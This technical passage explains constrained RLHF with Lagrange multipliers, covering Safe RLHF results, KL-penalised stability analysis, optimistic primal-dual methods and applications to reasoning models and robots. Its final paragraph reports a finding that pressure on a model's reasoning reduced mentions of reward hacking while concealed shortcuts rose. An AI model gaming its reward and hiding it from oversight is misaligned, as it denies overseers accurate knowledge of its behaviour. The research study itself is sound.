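(R − k − λ(C + k))/(1 + λ) = (R − λC)/(1 + λ) − k.

The pull towards the starting model stays the same as λ changes. If only the reward included k, the pull would weaken whenever λ rose, removing some of the damping just when the multiplier was most active.

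Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model. According to human annotators, the share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The model's helpfulness rating from human judges rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which converts wins in pairwise comparisons into ratings. These improvements cannot all be attributed to the Lagrange multiplier, because each round also added new human preferences. From the second round, the researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training set.

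Dai and colleagues tested the multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations. A fixed weight between those tested might have done as well as Safe RLHF, because with a KL penalty the best policy changes smoothly with the weight. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a return to a fixed penalty.

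### Training only until the reward reaches a target

In separate work from ReLOAD, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) reversed the roles of the two terms. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method, constrained PPO, which keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while each reward model's average score reaches a target. With targets t_i, the problem is

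min over λ_i ≥ 0, max over π, of −KL(π ‖ π_ref) + Σ_i λ_i(E[R_i] − t_i).

Each multiplier rises while its reward is below the target and falls while its reward is above the target. The policy trains on the rewards, weighted by these multipliers, minus the KL divergence, and the two updates repeat. With a single reward model, a fixed multiplier λ gives the same best policy as ordinary RLHF with β = 1/λ, so the method in effect learns the KL weight.

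The target for each reward model is its proxy point, the score beyond which more reward no longer means better responses. The 2025 paper found this point by training models on the reward alone, without a KL penalty, and comparing the scores they received with scores from a more reliable model. This takes extra training runs, and the reliable scores may be expensive to obtain.

Moskovitz and colleagues used several rule-based rewards, while the 2025 paper tested their method with one learned reward model. The 2025 paper also used clipping instead of a tanh function to keep the multipliers within bounds, because the tanh multipliers stayed high for too long. Tanh flattens near its limits, so a multiplier λ = tanh(w) falls only from 0.999 to 0.995 when w drops from 4 to 3.

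An engineer could apply the same reversal to an influence-seeking agent by minimising its impact while requiring a certain amount of influence. The agent would then have no reason to seek more than that amount. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the multiplier could still oscillate.

### Why training can oscillate despite the KL penalty

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) points out that the KL penalty makes the policy's side of the problem strongly concave, meaning it curves in every direction. The multiplier's side is still linear, and the paper shows that ordinary training can fail to converge.

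The example adds a KL penalty to Lu and colleagues' two-action bandit. The actions are two responses to one prompt. The first earns the reward, but the model may give it at most 30% of the time. The starting model gives the first response exactly 30% of the time, and β = 0.05. The best policy is therefore the starting model, with λ = 1.

Let p be the probability of the first response, z its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and z_ref the starting value of z. With both step sizes at 0.6, the ordinary updates are

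z ← z + 0.6[(1 − λ) − 0.05(z − z_ref)]

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.6(p − 0.3)).

The 0.05 term comes from the KL penalty and pulls z back towards its starting value. Near the solution, this pull removes about 3% of the squared size of the swings per step. But if both updates use the old values, the finite steps add about 7.6%, so each swing grows to about 1.7 times the last over a cycle of about 23 steps. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary training kept oscillating while their optimistic method settled.

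The method keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and λ. Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the next policy by taking a step from the actual policy, using the previous predicted λ.
2. Predict the next λ by taking a step from the actual λ, using the previous predicted policy's cost.
3. Update the actual policy, using the new predicted λ.
4. Update the actual λ, using the new predicted policy's cost.

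A second KL penalty in every policy step keeps the new policy close to the current one. In a network, only the actual policy needs gradients. The algorithm uses the predicted policy only to measure cost.

The table compares the methods near the solution. The figures come from linearising the updates, not from the paper.

| Updates in the two-response example | Change in distance from the solution per step |
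|---|---|
| Ordinary, both using old values | Grows by 2.3% |
| Ordinary, policy first and then λ | Shrinks by 1.5% |
| Optimistic for λ only | Shrinks by 1.3% |
| Optimistic for both | Shrinks by 5.8% |

Optimistic updates converge fastest in this example, but alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier also works. Li and colleagues' general description of constrained RLHF already does this, because it updates the multiplier using the updated policy. The example is therefore stronger evidence that a KL penalty does not guarantee stability than that engineers need optimistic updates.

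The same calculation gives a rough rule for real models. When both updates use old values, small swings die out if

(multiplier step size) × (variance of the cost) < β,

where the variance is among responses to the same prompt. In the example the left side is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126, more than twice β. If a cost model's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and β = 0.1, the multiplier's step size has to be below 0.004. Doubling the scale of the costs cuts this limit to a quarter. The rule assumes small errors and fresh cost estimates, and nobody has tested it on a language model.

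### What the optimistic method guarantees

Li and colleagues prove that the last policy and multiplier converge. The KL divergence of the current policy from the best one, plus the squared error in λ, is at most a constant times ρ^t after t rounds. With one constraint and scores between −R and R, their suggested step sizes give

ρ = max(3R/(3R + β), 50/63).

In the two-response example, ρ is about 0.984, so the bound halves every 42 rounds. It shrinks more slowly when the KL penalty is weaker. With R = 20 and β = 0.1, it halves only about every 416 rounds.

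This result assumes exact updates over all possible policies. It also assumes that at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, and that the starting model gives every possible response a probability of at least p_min, a positive minimum.

For neural networks, Li and colleagues prove only that training approaches a region around the solution. Errors in individual policy updates determine the size of the region, and the bound multiplies the error term by up to 2/(1 − ρ). That factor is 122 in the two-response example and about 1,200 when R = 20 and β = 0.1. The error term also depends on p_min, which is tiny for long responses. If the least likely word-piece always has a probability of one in a million, a response of 100 word-pieces can have a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

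### Testing the method on a language model

Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. Their dataset had about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. The learning rate was 0.00005 for both the language model and its critic, and the step size for λ was 0.5. They chose these large values to make ordinary training unstable.

At these settings, the optimistic method satisfied the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. The optimistic model's test responses also had better average scores for helpfulness and safety. However, the results were scored with the same reward and cost models used in training, so the scores could include gains from exploiting those models' errors. The comparison also doesn't show whether the optimistic method helps at step sizes an engineer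 would normally choose.

In the version tested, unlike the one in the theorem, only the multiplier used the optimistic gradient, 2g_t − g_{t−1}, applied to log λ. The language model trained with ordinary PPO. ReLOAD proves that this kind of one-sided optimism does not always converge. It converges in the two-response example because the KL penalty provides enough damping, so the experiment may depend on the KL penalty more than the theorem does.

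Li and colleagues describe two alternatives. Multi-shot methods are a form of dual descent, so they take a lot of computation. One-shot methods use the formula for the best policy to find λ without training the language model at each step, so λ and the model cannot keep changing in response to each other. But a real network may not be able to reproduce the policy that the formula assumes.

### Reasoning models and agents

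Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards correct answers and penalises length, with a smaller penalty per word for more important parts of the reasoning. The paper derives this reward from a constrained problem with a length budget but holds the multiplier constant, so the budget has no effect on training. *LACONIC* (2026) also applies constrained reinforcement learning to length.

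A robot controlled by a language model can lose old abilities while learning new ones. *SAMBAR* (2026) treats keeping the old knowledge as a constraint and enforces it with an augmented Lagrangian. It argues that a fixed penalty settles at a compromise, whereas a multiplier keeps rising until the model satisfies the constraint. But if the model cannot learn the new task without forgetting something, the multiplier will keep rising and the model will learn the new task less well.

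Several limits can also apply at once. In *Wireless Edge-Assisted Adaptive Latent Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action Models in Physical AI* (2026), a controller chooses among 12 reasoning settings for each robot task, subject to three limits on resource use and service quality. Each limit has its own multiplier, which changes after a fixed number of completed tasks. The method divides each excess by its limit, so going 10% over any limit raises that limit's multiplier by the same amount. This helps when the limits have different units, but it magnifies noise when a limit is close to zero.

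*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the language model's weights fixed and balances reward against cost while the model generates text. This prevents feedback between λ and the weights, but the model can't learn anything new.

### How this differs from robot benchmarks

In Safe RLHF, each episode is a single response. The prompt does not depend on the model's earlier actions, so the model, unlike a robot, can't move into a new part of an environment where its cost estimates are worse. This makes the control problem easier but limits how far the results apply to agents. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only single-turn conversations. An agent that takes hundreds of actions faces delayed costs, as in the robot tasks.

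Language model training has another advantage in the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behaviour throughout training. This helps because the starting model is already useful. Most of the robot methods have no comparable term, and their policies usually start from random behaviour. An influence-seeking agent that begins with no skills would also have no good starting policy to stay close to.

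The evidence about variation between runs is weaker for language models because training them is expensive. Spoor and colleagues, whose runs were less expensive, used ten seeds per setting. Dai and colleagues illustrate their multiplier's behaviour with curves from one round of training, and even a smooth curve from one round can't show how often a method fails.

Using a learned cost makes language model training more like training an agent with an impact penalty. The cost models in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified about 15% of test responses. That error rate is about six times the final share of harmful responses, so the researchers needed human labels to establish how safe the model had become. Training can also change the measured cost more than the model's behaviour, as it can with a learned impact penalty.

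Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Terms related to reward hacking (taking shortcuts to earn reward) became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but signs of such shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.
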